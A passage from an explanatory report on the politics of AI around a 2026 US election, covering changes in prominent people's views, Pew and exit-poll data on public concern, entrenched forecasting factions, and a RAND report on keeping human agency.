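In January 2026, three months after signing the call for a ban on superintelligence, Bengio said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of work at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. LawZero was developing an AI that would make honest predictions without having goals of its own. His argument may be right, but as LawZero's founder he has reason to think well of its work. Kokotajlo came to expect slower AI progress in 2025, but he later returned to his forecast of 2027.

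The timing of these changes is only weak evidence of what caused them. Altman moved toward concern after the Hugging Face attack, but Huang and Trump did not, which suggests that the attack was not enough to persuade people whatever their interests. The difference could also be because Huang and Trump started with different beliefs, or because nobody expects them to give their real reasons in public. Brockman's canceled donation is a rare case in which outsiders can see the pressure, but it does not show whether he had changed his mind about regulation.

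### What the public thinks

By Election Day, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Worry on this scale must cross party lines. Even if 55% of voters chose Democrats and all of them expected more harm than good, about a quarter of the remaining voters would have had to agree for the total to reach two thirds.

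The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A few years before, Republicans had been the more worried party. Pew found a larger gap on regulation, with 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusting the United States to regulate AI effectively. Opinions may have changed since, because respondents answered before the Hugging Face attack and before Democrats made technology companies a campaign target.

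The public divides over AI differently from the experts. Pew found in 2025 that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. But more than half of each group wanted more control over how AI was used in their lives, and more than half of each worried that regulation would not go far enough. Voters may also be reacting to issues that experts seldom argue about. At the midterms, 43 cities voted to restrict data centers, which a person can support without having an opinion on when AGI will arrive.

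### Forecasts as identities

The New York Times described "increasingly entrenched rival factions" in September. A forecast becomes part of someone's identity when they would lose friends, an audience or a job by giving it up. Campaign money entrenches the factions further, since a politician who changes position may face millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Bannon told the Pro-Human Assembly "We're not doomers" while demanding curbs on AI companies, so he wanted some of the slowdown advocates' policies without their label.

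But the camps are not completely closed. Hinton and Kokotajlo changed their forecasts in public, and the rival forecasters behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* wrote a joint article. The greater danger may be that Republicans and Democrats each adopt a camp as their own. Republicans could respond to their defeat by moving toward regulation, as Donalds did, or by defending AI because Democrats attack it. Researchers could measure the influence of party loyalty by showing voters the same audit law, telling some that Trump proposed it and others that Sanders did, and comparing support within each party.

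In March 2026 the RAND Corporation published *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, in which Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two things before it can realize the benefits of AI. The first is a way for people and AI to coexist in which people keep "meaningful agency". The second is a global security system stable enough for rival powers to build that coexistence, and each depends on the other. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai welcomed the emphasis on agency and on keeping humanity's options open, which suggests that the idea has some appeal in China too.

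Almost every camp could endorse meaningful agency, partly because each would mean something different by it. Ethicists think people lose it when software refuses them a loan, MIRI thinks superintelligence would end it, and Andreessen thinks AI will give people more of it. The point about security is more demanding, because it requires rival countries to stay stable enough to cooperate while they compete. Sanders and Bannon could both accept that aim and still disagree about whether a treaty or an embargo would achieve it.
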